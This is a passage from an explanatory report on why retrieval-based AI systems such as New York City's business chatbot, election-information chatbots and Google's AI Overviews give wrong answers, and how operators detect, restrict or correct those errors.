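OTI rejected the audit's conclusions, and most of the dispute was about what to divide by. The agency claimed more than 95% accuracy and said negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses. The auditors replied that OTI had left some questions out of its total. With every question counted, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, but only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. That is 71% of the ratings and about 2.3% of the questions,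 so both sides were probably counting much the same complaints. Neither percentage measures accuracy well, because annoyed users are more likely to rate an answer, and a shop owner who believes a wrong answer about tips has no reason to complain.

OTI also reported almost no hallucinations. Its definition covered false or invented answers, including any that drew on content from outside the two city websites. It is unclear whether a reviewer would count an answer copied faithfully from an outdated city page as a hallucination, and such an error could easily pass as well grounded.

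Early in 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said cutting the bot could save money as he discussed a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that its maintenance cost was unclear. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the beta test had ended.

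### How retrieval works and how to maintain it

A system like New York's first turns its documents into a searchable index and then has to keep that index in line with the documents. A typical system needs these steps:

1. Split each page into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a long page covers too many subjects to match any one question well.
2. Index the passages by meaning. A separate model converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
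3. Fetch the passages closest to the question. The software converts the question into a vector too and takes, say, the five nearest passages.
4. Give those passages to the language model with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. Check the source pages regularly. When one has changed, remove all its old passages and index the new text.
6. Delete passages from pages that no longer exist, and look for copies of the same text elsewhere.
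7. Record for every passage which page and version it came from, and the dates between which its content applies.
8. After each update, rerun a fixed list of questions with known answers.

The usual measure of closeness in the third step is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors for two texts point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. It measures whether the texts are about the same thing, so a false sentence about the minimum wage can score as high as a true one.

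Splitting documents into passages also causes errors. If a heading gives the date a wage takes effect and the document is split just below that heading, the passage containing the wage no longer includes the date. Some systems therefore copy the page title and headings into every passage.

The fifth step often fails without anyone noticing. If the software adds a page's new text without removing the old, both versions stay in the index, but anyone who checks the website will see only the correct one. Even when the old text is removed, other pages may still repeat the outdated information. A city's minimum wage, for example, might appear on the labour page, in a guide to hiring staff and in a checklist for opening a restaurant, all maintained by different people.

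### Fifteen dollars or sixteen

Suppose a café owner asks on 4 April 2024, "What is the minimum wage in New York City?" An old passage reads, "The minimum wage in New York City is $15.00 per hour." A new one reads, "From 1 January 2024, the minimum wage in New York City is $16.00 per hour." The old passage may well score slightly higher because it has no extra words about a date. If the scores were 0.93 and 0.91, figures invented for this example, both passages would be among the five nearest and the model would receive both wages. If two more pages repeated the old wage, the model would receive $15 three times and $16 once.

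Always using the newest page fails when someone announces a change before it takes effect. New York had already set its next minimum wage increase, to $16.50 from January 2025. The editing dates in this example are invented.

| Passage | Last edited | Period in which it applies | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to hiring staff | June 2022 | Until 31 December 2023 | $15.00 |
| Minimum wage page | December 2023 | 1 January to 31 December 2024 | $16.00 |
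| Notice of the next increase | March 2024 | From 1 January 2025 | $16.50 |

On 4 April 2024, the "newest wins" rule selects the notice and gives $16.50, which is wrong. A better rule keeps only passages whose period includes the date the question is about. That leaves the second passage, so the model never receives the other two numbers. If the owner asks what she owed an employee in November 2023, the same rule selects $15, provided the software detects that the question is about the past. Deleting the old guide would have made that question unanswerable. It therefore makes sense to delete stray copies but keep expired rules, marked with an end date.

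The weak point is that somebody has to enter the dates. Many web pages have none, and a program that infers them from the text will sometimes get them wrong. The test questions need dates too, because the right answer to "What is the minimum wage?" changed three times while the bot was online, in January of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### Three faults behind a wrong answer

Even correctly dating every document in the index would not have prevented every error. A wrong answer can come from a wrong document, a search that misses the right document, or a model that misinterprets the passages it receives. An operator who has logged those passages can usually tell which of these caused the error.

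| Fault | What the log contains | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| The document is wrong or out of date | A passage with the same wrong answer | Correcting, replacing or deleting the document |
| The search misses the right document | No correct passage, though the index has one | Removing old copies that crowd it out, or changing the splitting or the search |
| The model misreads the document | A correct passage and a different answer | A better model or prompt, or software that compares the answer with the passage |

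Database maintenance repairs the first fault and part of the second. It helps the search when outdated copies have taken all five places or when the needed page was never indexed. It doesn't help when the owner asks about "gratuities" and the search fails to match the word to a page on tips, and it doesn't prevent misreading.

A rough calculation gives the limit. If d is the share of questions for which the documents are right, f the share of those for which the search finds the right passage, and m the share of those that the model then reads correctly, then, leaving out lucky guesses,

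share of correct answers = d × f × m

With d = 0.80, f = 0.90 and m = 0.95, the system answers 68% of questions correctly. Perfect documents would raise this to 85.5%. But if 98% of the documents were already correct, the system would answer about 84% of questions correctly, and months of further work on the documents would add less than two percentage points.

Little is documented about what caused the New York chatbot's errors. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Reuters' questions about them. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was working with the city to make the answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". This suggests that the answers weren't always based on that documentation, though Microsoft did not say so.

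The rest is inference, and the likely faults differ between answers. Quartz found the correct rule on vouchers on the city's website, which explains that discrimination against voucher holders has been illegal since 2008. The law against refusing cash dates from 2020. Both rules were years old when the bot launched, so a recently outdated index probably doesn't explain the errors. It is more likely that the search missed the right page or the model misread it. Shops in much of the United States may refuse cash, so a model that fell back on its training data would tend to get New York's rule wrong. The error about tips may have been a misreading, because New York lets some employers count tips towards the minimum wage, which is easy to confuse with keeping them.

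Of the chatbot's errors, the minimum wage is the most likely to have come from an outdated document. The $15 figure was correct at launch and became wrong eleven weeks later, so an index the city had not refreshed would produce this error. But the model had also been trained on years of text in which New York's minimum wage was $15, and it might have given that figure even with the current page supplied. The retrieval log would show which page the model was given.

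The auditors also suggested that answers might be inconsistent because the agency kept updating the underlying data. That could explain differences from one month to the next, but it doesn't explain well why the chatbot refused a question about a restaurant's rubbish and then answered it in detail when they asked again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the results, as did the word order in a question about summer camps for a five-year-old. The documents were presumably the same each time, so the trouble was more likely in the search, the random variation in the model's output, or whatever step decided which questions were in scope. The auditors pointed out that this inconsistency may be hardest on people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

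The city's move to newer models would mainly have helped the chatbot avoid misreading its reference documents. If Foard was right that errors fell afterwards, misreading had probably caused at least some of them.

### Experiments with wrong and outdated documents

Researchers can separate these faults by choosing what text to give the model. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected more than 1,200 questions in six fields, including drug doses and Olympic records, each with a text containing the answer. They altered the answers in the texts, some slightly and some absurdly, and gave the questions and altered texts to six models, including GPT-4o. When a model's own answer was correct, it adopted the wrong one from the text more than 60% of the time. The models did this less often the further the altered answer was from the truth.

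By that pattern, $15 is a dangerous error because it is close to the truth and was recently correct. Newer models may be better at detecting such errors. But a developer can't simply train a model to disregard its documents, because the system depends on the model using a new page that lists $16 even when its training data points to $15. A model has no general way to determine which figure is out of date, so recorded dates are very useful.

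After a city adds the correct page, its chatbot can still give wrong answers if the old page stays. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this problem with *HoH*, a benchmark of questions about facts that changed between successive versions of texts. Models were substantially less accurate when given outdated passages alongside current ones, and some answers repeated the outdated fact. The systems they tested had trouble both finding the right version and using it.

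A chatbot can give more wrong answers when the documents it retrieves lack the needed information than when it has no documents. In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Joren, Zhang and colleagues sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Google's small open model Gemma answered about 10% of questions wrongly with no documents and about 66% with insufficient ones. The insufficient text seems to have made the model less likely to decline. Larger models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did well with sufficient text, but with insufficient text they also often answered wrongly instead of declining. A city that takes an outdated page offline without replacing it can therefore leave its chatbot giving a different wrong answer.

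### Tests of legal research tools

Legal databases are a demanding test of retrieval because professional editors maintain them and their customers pay for accuracy. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked three commercial tools and GPT-4, which had no legal database, just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

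| | Hallucinated answers | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 65% of answers accurate |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | More than 60% of answers incomplete |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 42% of answers accurate |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 43% | |

Retrieval helped, but the tools still hallucinated in a sixth to a third of their answers, even though their documents were far better kept than a city's website. In one error that resembles the minimum wage problem, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from a 1992 judgment, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Lawyers need to read overruled cases, so the old judgment can't be deleted. Instead, the index has to record that a later decision replaced it, and the software has to use that record. This is harder than with a wage, because a court can overrule one part of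 a judgment and leave the rest standing.

Magesh and colleagues tested the tools in 2024, so the percentages are out of date. A study published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal tools and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers, and all four AI products scored higher overall. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so their results can't be used to measure how much any one tool improved.

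### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules pose the same difficulties as New York's business rules, and corrections to them are useless after a fixed date. They differ between states, sometimes between counties, and change from one election to the next. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, written for the broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) reported on 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections, that chatbots were getting these rules wrong.

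The main evidence came from a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by its founder, Gardner (2026), reports the results. Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them verbatim to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. They covered 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

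In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave equally many answers, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving earlier ones because a voter could miss the real deadline.

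The published figures don't separate the three faults. A late deadline could come from an old page, from a search that found another state's rules, or from a misreading. Answers across the whole study had about ten citations each, so a general lack of sources probably doesn't explain the errors. Unlike New York, these companies can't correct most of the pages they retrieve, although they can restrict which sites they use.

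Missing documents may be part of the problem for Spanish speakers. The chatbots refused to answer, failed or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the Spanish answers' citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a different study, which found that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That figure is higher partly because it includes incomplete answers, and it can't be compared directly with the 13.9%.

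Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned whether the test reflected what voters see. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange, which NPR reported. The researchers had done part of their work through an API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the model. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

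Aciman's objection is reasonable in principle, since Claude's website adds a system prompt that API users don't automatically get. But the missing safeguards may not have corrected a deadline. In its update on election safeguards, Anthropic describes the extra monitoring and system prompt on its deployed models as a way to reduce election-related abuse. Aciman also mentioned a recent change to the website's default instructions, meant to improve responses to people asking for voting advice. A system prompt can instruct a model to look up a deadline or send the user to an official site, but it can't update an outdated page. The nonprofit's comparison is more relevant evidence, though it was internal. Outsiders could judge for themselves if answers to the same questions, collected on the same day from the website and the API, were published side by side. Even if the website did better, the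 API results would matter to anyone who builds a voting guide on Claude without adding equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI chose to have somebody maintain the documents. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes, in an update from 20 October, how ChatGPT now receives information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes throughout the election period. Answers also link to official sources. New York's bot needed the same upkeep, by people responsible for noticing when a rule changes. How much the service improved ChatGPT's answers is unknown, because the one-in-ten error rate comes from the same month in which OpenAI announced that the service was live, and Gardner gives no separate figures for before and after.

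## Google's AI Overviews: restricting sources and switching off answers

New York City owned the pages behind its chatbot and could have corrected them, but Google can't do that with AI Overviews, the short written answers above the links on many of its search results pages. Google's software retrieves web pages related to the search, and a version of its Gemini model writes an answer from them, with links to the sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that more than two billion people encounter these answers and that many may not realise a machine wrote them.

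Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. These cited pages on 7,479 sites, more than half of which came up only once. Google can't correct other people's pages or put expiry dates on them, and vetting every site in advance is hardly practical when so many are cited so rarely. Google therefore mostly fixes overviews by restricting which pages the model may use or which searches get an overview.

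### Rocks, glue and the changes of May 2024

Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including one about how many rocks to eat and one that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google then published an explanation.

Before the screenshots spread, practically no one had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" and hardly anyone had written seriously about it. Google calls this a "data void". One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the overview repeated it. The advice to put glue on pizza came from a joking or trolling post on a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the model had misread the wording of a page. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking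 during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

Google argued that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other language models do, because they show only information that top search results support. The glue advice is still a hallucination in the wider sense, but the distinction helps in choosing a repair, because a model that summarises its sources more accurately may still repeat the joke behind the advice.

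Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and humour as sources, and the use of users' posts in answers that could give misleading advice. It also improved its detection of nonsensical queries, stopped showing overviews for queries where they had proved less helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. It already aimed not to show them for hard news.

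Limiting sources has good coverage because it works for every search that would have led to the joke, however the user words it. But it also excludes useful posts. Google describes forums as often a great source of first-hand information, and the only person who has written about a rattle in a particular washing machine may well have done so on one. Google limited such sources without banning them. In spring 2026, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five sites that overviews cited most, and together supplied nearly 13% of the citations that Xu and colleagues counted. Some of these are probably posts by broadcasters or sports clubs, so the figure doesn't measure how much bad advice gets through.

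Switching off an overview is cruder than restricting its sources, but it inconveniences the user less than a chatbot's refusal because the ordinary links are still there. Deciding which searches to exclude is difficult. "How many rocks should I eat?" looks like nonsense, but a pregnant woman who craves clay might seriously ask whether she can eat some.

Google published no figures on how much the changes helped. It reported content-policy violations for fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview, but that figure covers harmful or obscene answers, not ordinary errors. Google also wrote that it works on updates for broad sets of queries, including new ones, and doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one."

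### Two liver-test queries

In a January 2026 case, the Guardian asked Google what results are normal in liver blood tests, and then asked the same question with the term "liver function tests". Both overviews listed numbers without accounting for a patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with liver disease could mistake a bad result for a normal one and put off seeing a doctor. The overviews for both queries then disappeared. They were still absent two days after the Guardian announced the removal, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

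The Guardian also tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), and both still produced an overview. Several hours after the newspaper published its story, the technology site TechCrunch found no overview for any of these variants, according to TechBriefly.

When the Guardian checked, the fix covered the two reported queries but missed two obvious abbreviations of the same question. The change over the next few hours could mean that Google added the newly published phrases to a list, fixing queries one by one, or that it applied a broader rule that took time to reach all its servers. Overviews can also differ between identical searches made seconds apart, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, so a single search without one is weak evidence of a fix.

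To test whether Google had blocked a list of specific queries or applied a broader rule, an outsider could have kept some rewordings unpublished. If "lft reference range" stopped producing an overview after a newspaper printed it, while an unpublished query such as "is an ALT of 60 too high" (ALT is a liver enzyme) still produced one, Google would probably be working from a list. But the reported checks all used phrases the Guardian had printed.

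Google told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals and that it works to "make broad improvements". Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it. In 2024 Google had also mentioned established processes for removing responses that break its policies, so it may both remove individual responses and make broader changes. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, called the removal excellent news, but she worried that Google could turn off the overview for a single search without tackling the bigger problem of overviews about health.

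Later figures support her. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) and got an overview for 96.4% of them. Xu and colleagues had found overviews for only 27% of trending health searches, but those are mostly short phrases, and full questions trigger overviews far more often.

After Google removed the overviews, users saw excerpts from ordinary results instead. In several cases the top result was the Guardian's article about the removal, which does little to help someone understand a blood test. Excerpts may also lack the context that the overviews left out. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. It found medical safeguards in 11% of overviews and only 7% of featured snippets, the excerpts that Google displays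 prominently among its results.

Google also kept offering AI Mode, its chat-style search, for the same queries. It had removed an answer from one place on the page without changing what the model would write. Adding a sentence to the overview to explain that normal ranges depend on sex, age and the laboratory would have come closer to fixing the problem.

### The Munich injunction

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI overview began, in translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then listed subscription traps, digital content that customers paid for and never received, and frequent name changes. Six days later, another overview also listed invoices for phone calls that never took place.

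The overviews had mixed the publisher up with other companies. Their first source was a law firm's article that doesn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers' lawyers then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the text changed, and new overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

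On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I granted the two publishers an interim injunction in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). It bans Google from repeating eight claims about one publisher and seven about its subsidiary. For each breach, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or order up to six months' detention for members of its management.

Search engines in Germany normally have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this protection doesn't extend to overviews, because they are Google's own statements. The model had arranged and summarised the search results in its own words. Above all, the overviews contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. The court added that Google could have discovered this by comparing the text with its sources, but had not done so even after the complaint.

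Google had argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a statement isn't excused because others can disprove it, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

A sworn statement established that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. The court ruled against Google on several other claims, such as the one about unanswered letters, without finding that they had been shown to be false. Google had the burden of proving those claims and offered only customer reviews, which the court considered insufficient. The court rejected the publishers' requests to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collector and a sentence that appeared in neither overview.

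Google's defence failed even though the new text was correct. Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed answers, but it had not signed an undertaking with a penalty and, by its own account, couldn't rule out that the claims would return. The court was in effect asking whether the correction would last, and a few months of better answers didn't establish that.

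Google said it was reviewing the decision, "which is not yet final", and repeated that people can dig deeper and verify what they see, according to an 11 June update to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site that analysed the written judgment, notes that Google can appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the injunction as in force. It is unclear whether Google has appealed.

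Other German courts may not follow the Munich court. Four days after its ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, suggests that the duty to check an answer after a complaint may matter more to operators than whose statement the answer is. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an appeal in a different case, from Hamm.

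### Stopping a claim in every wording

Google objected that the publishers' request didn't specify any search terms. The court replied that the claims were clear enough from the two overviews. Switching off the overview for "Verlagshaus24 Betrugsmasche" isn't enough to comply with such an order, because German courts generally treat a ban as covering statements that are the same in substance. A user might ask whether the shop is reliable, or ask about the subsidiary, and the model might write "rip-off" where it previously wrote "scam".

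A system that reliably stopped the claims would need to do something like this with every draft:

1. Recognise the company under all its names and misspellings, and distinguish it from companies with similar names.
2. Split the draft into single claims, replacing words such as "the firm" with the name.
3. Compare the meaning of each claim with the banned ones.
4. Check that the cited pages support the claim and are about the same company.
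5. Remove the claim, or withhold the whole overview.
6. Rerun a set of test searches whenever the model, the index or the rules change.

The third step requires more than a list of forbidden words. The corrected overview includes a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, which puts the publisher's name and an accusation in the same sentence. A word filter would block this correction along with the original error.

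The second step also loses some claims. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split overviews into claims for their study, and when they checked 100 overviews by hand, it had found about 83% of the facts. A filter with the same gap would never examine one fact in six. Even a much better one would let some through if enough people searched:

expected repeats = overviews about the company × share of drafts with the claim × share the filter misses

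To use invented figures, if a claim appeared in 5% of 20,000 draft overviews a year, a filter that missed 2% of those 1,000 drafts would still let the claim through 20 times.

Google could instead withhold overviews for every search that contains the company's name, much as some chatbots have blocked personal names. This would cover more wordings of the search, but it would also remove overviews about the company's delivery times or railway books. Google would also have to check the output to catch searches such as "publishers with subscription traps", where the name appears only in the answer.

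Training the model on corrected facts about one publisher would probably do little, because the accusations came from retrieved pages and the model attached them to the wrong company. Training it to tell similar names apart is more promising and could also help other companies.

### How accurate the overviews are

Oumi, which sells tools for building and checking AI models, tested overviews for the New York Times. Its results are the best known of 2026, but the two academic studies used larger or more specialised sets of searches and measured different things.

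| | Searches | Collected in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | 4,326 difficult factual questions | February | 91% of answers correct, 67% of claims supported by their sources |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | March and April | 89% of claims supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | September | About 57% of cited statements supported, 38% of points on physicians' criteria |

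Oumi used SimpleQA, on which OpenAI compared two of its own models, and had GPT-5 check each overview against the known answer. In an earlier round in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, 85% were correct. That rose to 91% after Google switched to Gemini 3. This is the clearest measured improvement in overviews, and it followed a change of model rather than a new restriction, although Google may have altered other parts of the system in those months.

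Between October and February, AI Overviews became more accurate, but users were less likely to be able to confirm a correct answer by following the links. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support from their sources rose from 37% to 56%. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that about 54% of overviews were both correct and fully supported in October, and about 40% in February.

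Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a corrected version of the test with about a quarter as many questions. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. This largely answers the objection about errors, but not the one about the choice of questions. OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches are probably easier.

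Oumi's standard for support was also strict, because it compared claims with the passages that the overviews linked to. A claim from elsewhere on the same page could count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages, which probably explains part of the gap between 67% and 89%. Most of the 11% of claims that failed their test were missing from the text. Only 2.7% of all claims contradicted a source, and for another 1.4% the sources disagreed with one another. The researchers left out social media pages, so a claim from a YouTube video could also count as missing. An average overview contained about 13 claims, of which one or two lacked support.

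People checked 100 of these verdicts, spread evenly over the categories, and agreed with 98. That level of agreement makes this the best measurement of how faithfully overviews reflect their sources in everyday searches, though half the searches were about sport. It doesn't measure whether the answers are true, so the answer about eating rocks would have passed because its source supported it.

Agnoli and colleagues come closer to measuring whether health overviews are accurate. They took their questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews. The overviews lost points mostly through omissions, as in the liver-test case. This scoring is partly unfair, because the physicians wrote their criteria for chatbots that give longer answers. Inaccurate or harmful claims are harder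 to excuse. Physicians had named at least one specific claim of this kind to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of those overviews contained one or more. One such claim was that patients should check their blood levels every two weeks while on a drug that can become toxic within days.

None of these studies measures the share of false answers in everyday use. Search Engine Land estimated from Google's five trillion searches a year that tens of millions of answers may be wrong every hour, but this assumes that every search produces an overview. If overviews appear for 13.7% of searches, as Xu and colleagues found, the same calculation gives about seven million an hour. That figure still applies the error rate for difficult questions to all searches, including simple ones such as looking up football scores.

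The measurements also suggest that better sources would help less than one might expect from the glue answer. Compared with the top five ordinary results, the health overviews drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on universities and government, so Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google favor university and government pages. But in their data, the quality of the cited pages was almost unrelated to the overview's score, and overviews without any source scored about as well as the rest. One explanation they offer is that Gemini writes largely from what it learned in training and finds matching links afterwards, in which case restricting the sources would change the links more than the answers.

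The researchers also urge Google to switch off overviews when a health question becomes too complex or risky, which they call an easy step. Risk is a poor criterion by their own figures, because high-risk questions scored best. Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of the emergency questions, and switching them off would remove that advice from the top of the page. Complexity looks more useful, since scores for accuracy and completeness fell from 77% on the simplest questions to 36% on the most complex. But Google couldn't measure complexity as the researchers did, by counting the criteria that physicians had written for each question, because ordinary searches don't come with such criteria.

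## Checking and rewriting answers before the user sees them

Google's restrictions on AI Overviews mostly apply to the search or the sources, before the model writes anything. An operator can also check the model's draft against its source, and correct or withhold it before the user sees it. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such a service, which Microsoft has used in its own products. They tested it mainly on summaries of documents and transcripts. It checks only for errors that a person could find by comparing the text with its source.

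### Five steps from draft to correction

Suppose a meeting transcript contains the sentence "Maria Lopez will present the budget in June, and Tom Reed will review it in July." The model's summary reads, "Tom Reed will present the budget in June at the Denver office." The service handles the summary as follows:

1. Find names and numbers. A program picks out people, places, dates and similar details, and looks for any that the source lacks. It catches "Denver" but not "Tom Reed", because he is in the transcript.
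2. Test whether the source supports each statement. A second model estimates whether the source implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as natural language inference. This step can catch the mix-up between Lopez and Reed.
3. Locate the unsupported words. A third model gives every word a score, so it can mark "Tom Reed" and "at the Denver office" and leave the rest alone.
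4. Combine the signals. A set of decision trees turns the results of the first three steps into one number, the likelihood that the text contains a hallucination. The operator chooses the threshold above which the service acts.
5. Rewrite the text. OpenAI's GPT-4 receives the summary along with what the detectors found, and corrects it. The service then checks the new version and blocks it if it still fails.

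The first step alone would miss most errors. Wang and colleagues examined 500 outputs and found hallucinations in 34. New names accounted for only 5% of the errors that could be checked against the source. Far more often, the summary attached a real name or date to the wrong thing.

GPT-4 could have done all the checking, but it took 7.9 seconds per request, while the models in the second and third steps took 1.2 and 1.3 seconds. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which language models tended to accept their own output as correct. They still used GPT-4 to label about 10,000 training examples for the decision trees and to highlight the false words from which the third model learned.

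### Results on test data and live traffic

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall is the share of errors it catches. The table gives both for 1,400 summaries from Microsoft's internal test set and 1,700 from SummaC, a public test set.

| | Precision, internal | Recall, internal | Precision, public | Recall, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | 50% | 40% | 90% | 57% |
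| Support for statements | 54% | 59% | 86% | 72% |
| Unsupported words | 61% | 67% | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 66% | 90% | 74% |

The word-level model nearly matched GPT-4 and took a sixth of the time. But on Microsoft's own summaries, about four in ten of its flags were wrong, and it missed a third of the errors. The paper doesn't report these figures for the combined score, so it's hard to judge from these tests how much the fourth step helps.

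For live use, the team set the threshold high to avoid blocking too much. In a trial on 630 bullet points, the service flagged 25. A human labeller confirmed that 15 of those were errors and found that the rewrite had fixed 10 of them. The paper doesn't report how many errors remained among the 605 points that passed.

On samples of live traffic, GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of the flags and judged more than half of the rewrites successful. The human agreed with 60%, but checked only 25 flags, so the difference could be chance. GPT-4 had also labelled the detectors' training data, so it will tend to share their mistakes. However, when the team checked 20 cases where GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed, the humans were wrong in 11, mostly because they had overlooked an error.

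The team also had to decide how thorough the rewriting should be. A long prompt, which had GPT-4 reason through the whole text and rewrite it, fixed 66.0% of hallucinations and produced 587 tokens (word fragments) on average. A short prompt, which had it change only the faulty sentences, fixed 44.7% and produced 130 tokens. Microsoft chose the short prompt because it was faster, even though it corrected less. Only 3.2% of outputs went to the rewriter, so the short prompt adds about four tokens per output on average across all traffic.

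At first the service only blocked the outputs it flagged, which were 3.2% of the total. Adding the rewriter reduced the share blocked to 0.58% over a month of traffic. Half of all checks finished within about 1.2 seconds, and 98% within 2.4 seconds. Rewriting added another 4.7 seconds at the 98th percentile, but most users never had to wait for it.

The lower block rate means that about 82% of the outputs the service would previously have blocked reached users, but this doesn't mean that 82% of the errors were fixed. In the trial with the human labeller, 10 flags were false alarms and 10 errors were fixed, so a perfect second check would have released 20 of the 25 points, or 80%, which is close to the live figure. But some outputs may have passed the second check with errors, and the block rate doesn't measure how many.

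### Why many alarms are false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if most answers are sound. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 answers contain a falsehood. A detector catches 80% of these, which is 400, and wrongly flags 4% of the 9,500 sound answers, which is 380. It flags 780 answers in total, nearly half of them sound, and misses 100 falsehoods. In general,

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

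where b is the share of answers with a falsehood (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the share of sound answers that the detector wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates.

| Answers with a falsehood, of 10,000 | Caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| 500 | 400 | 380 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 320 | 83% |

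As models improve, the base rate of hallucinations, b, falls and a larger share of the alarms is false, even though the detector hasn't changed. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use without the base rate in the test that produced it. Base rates vary widely. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models hallucinated on 2.5% of questions in one test and 93% in another.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested its detector on 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. Twenty of them contained a real hallucination, made by the human reviewer. The detector caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 252, so only 7% of its flags were right.

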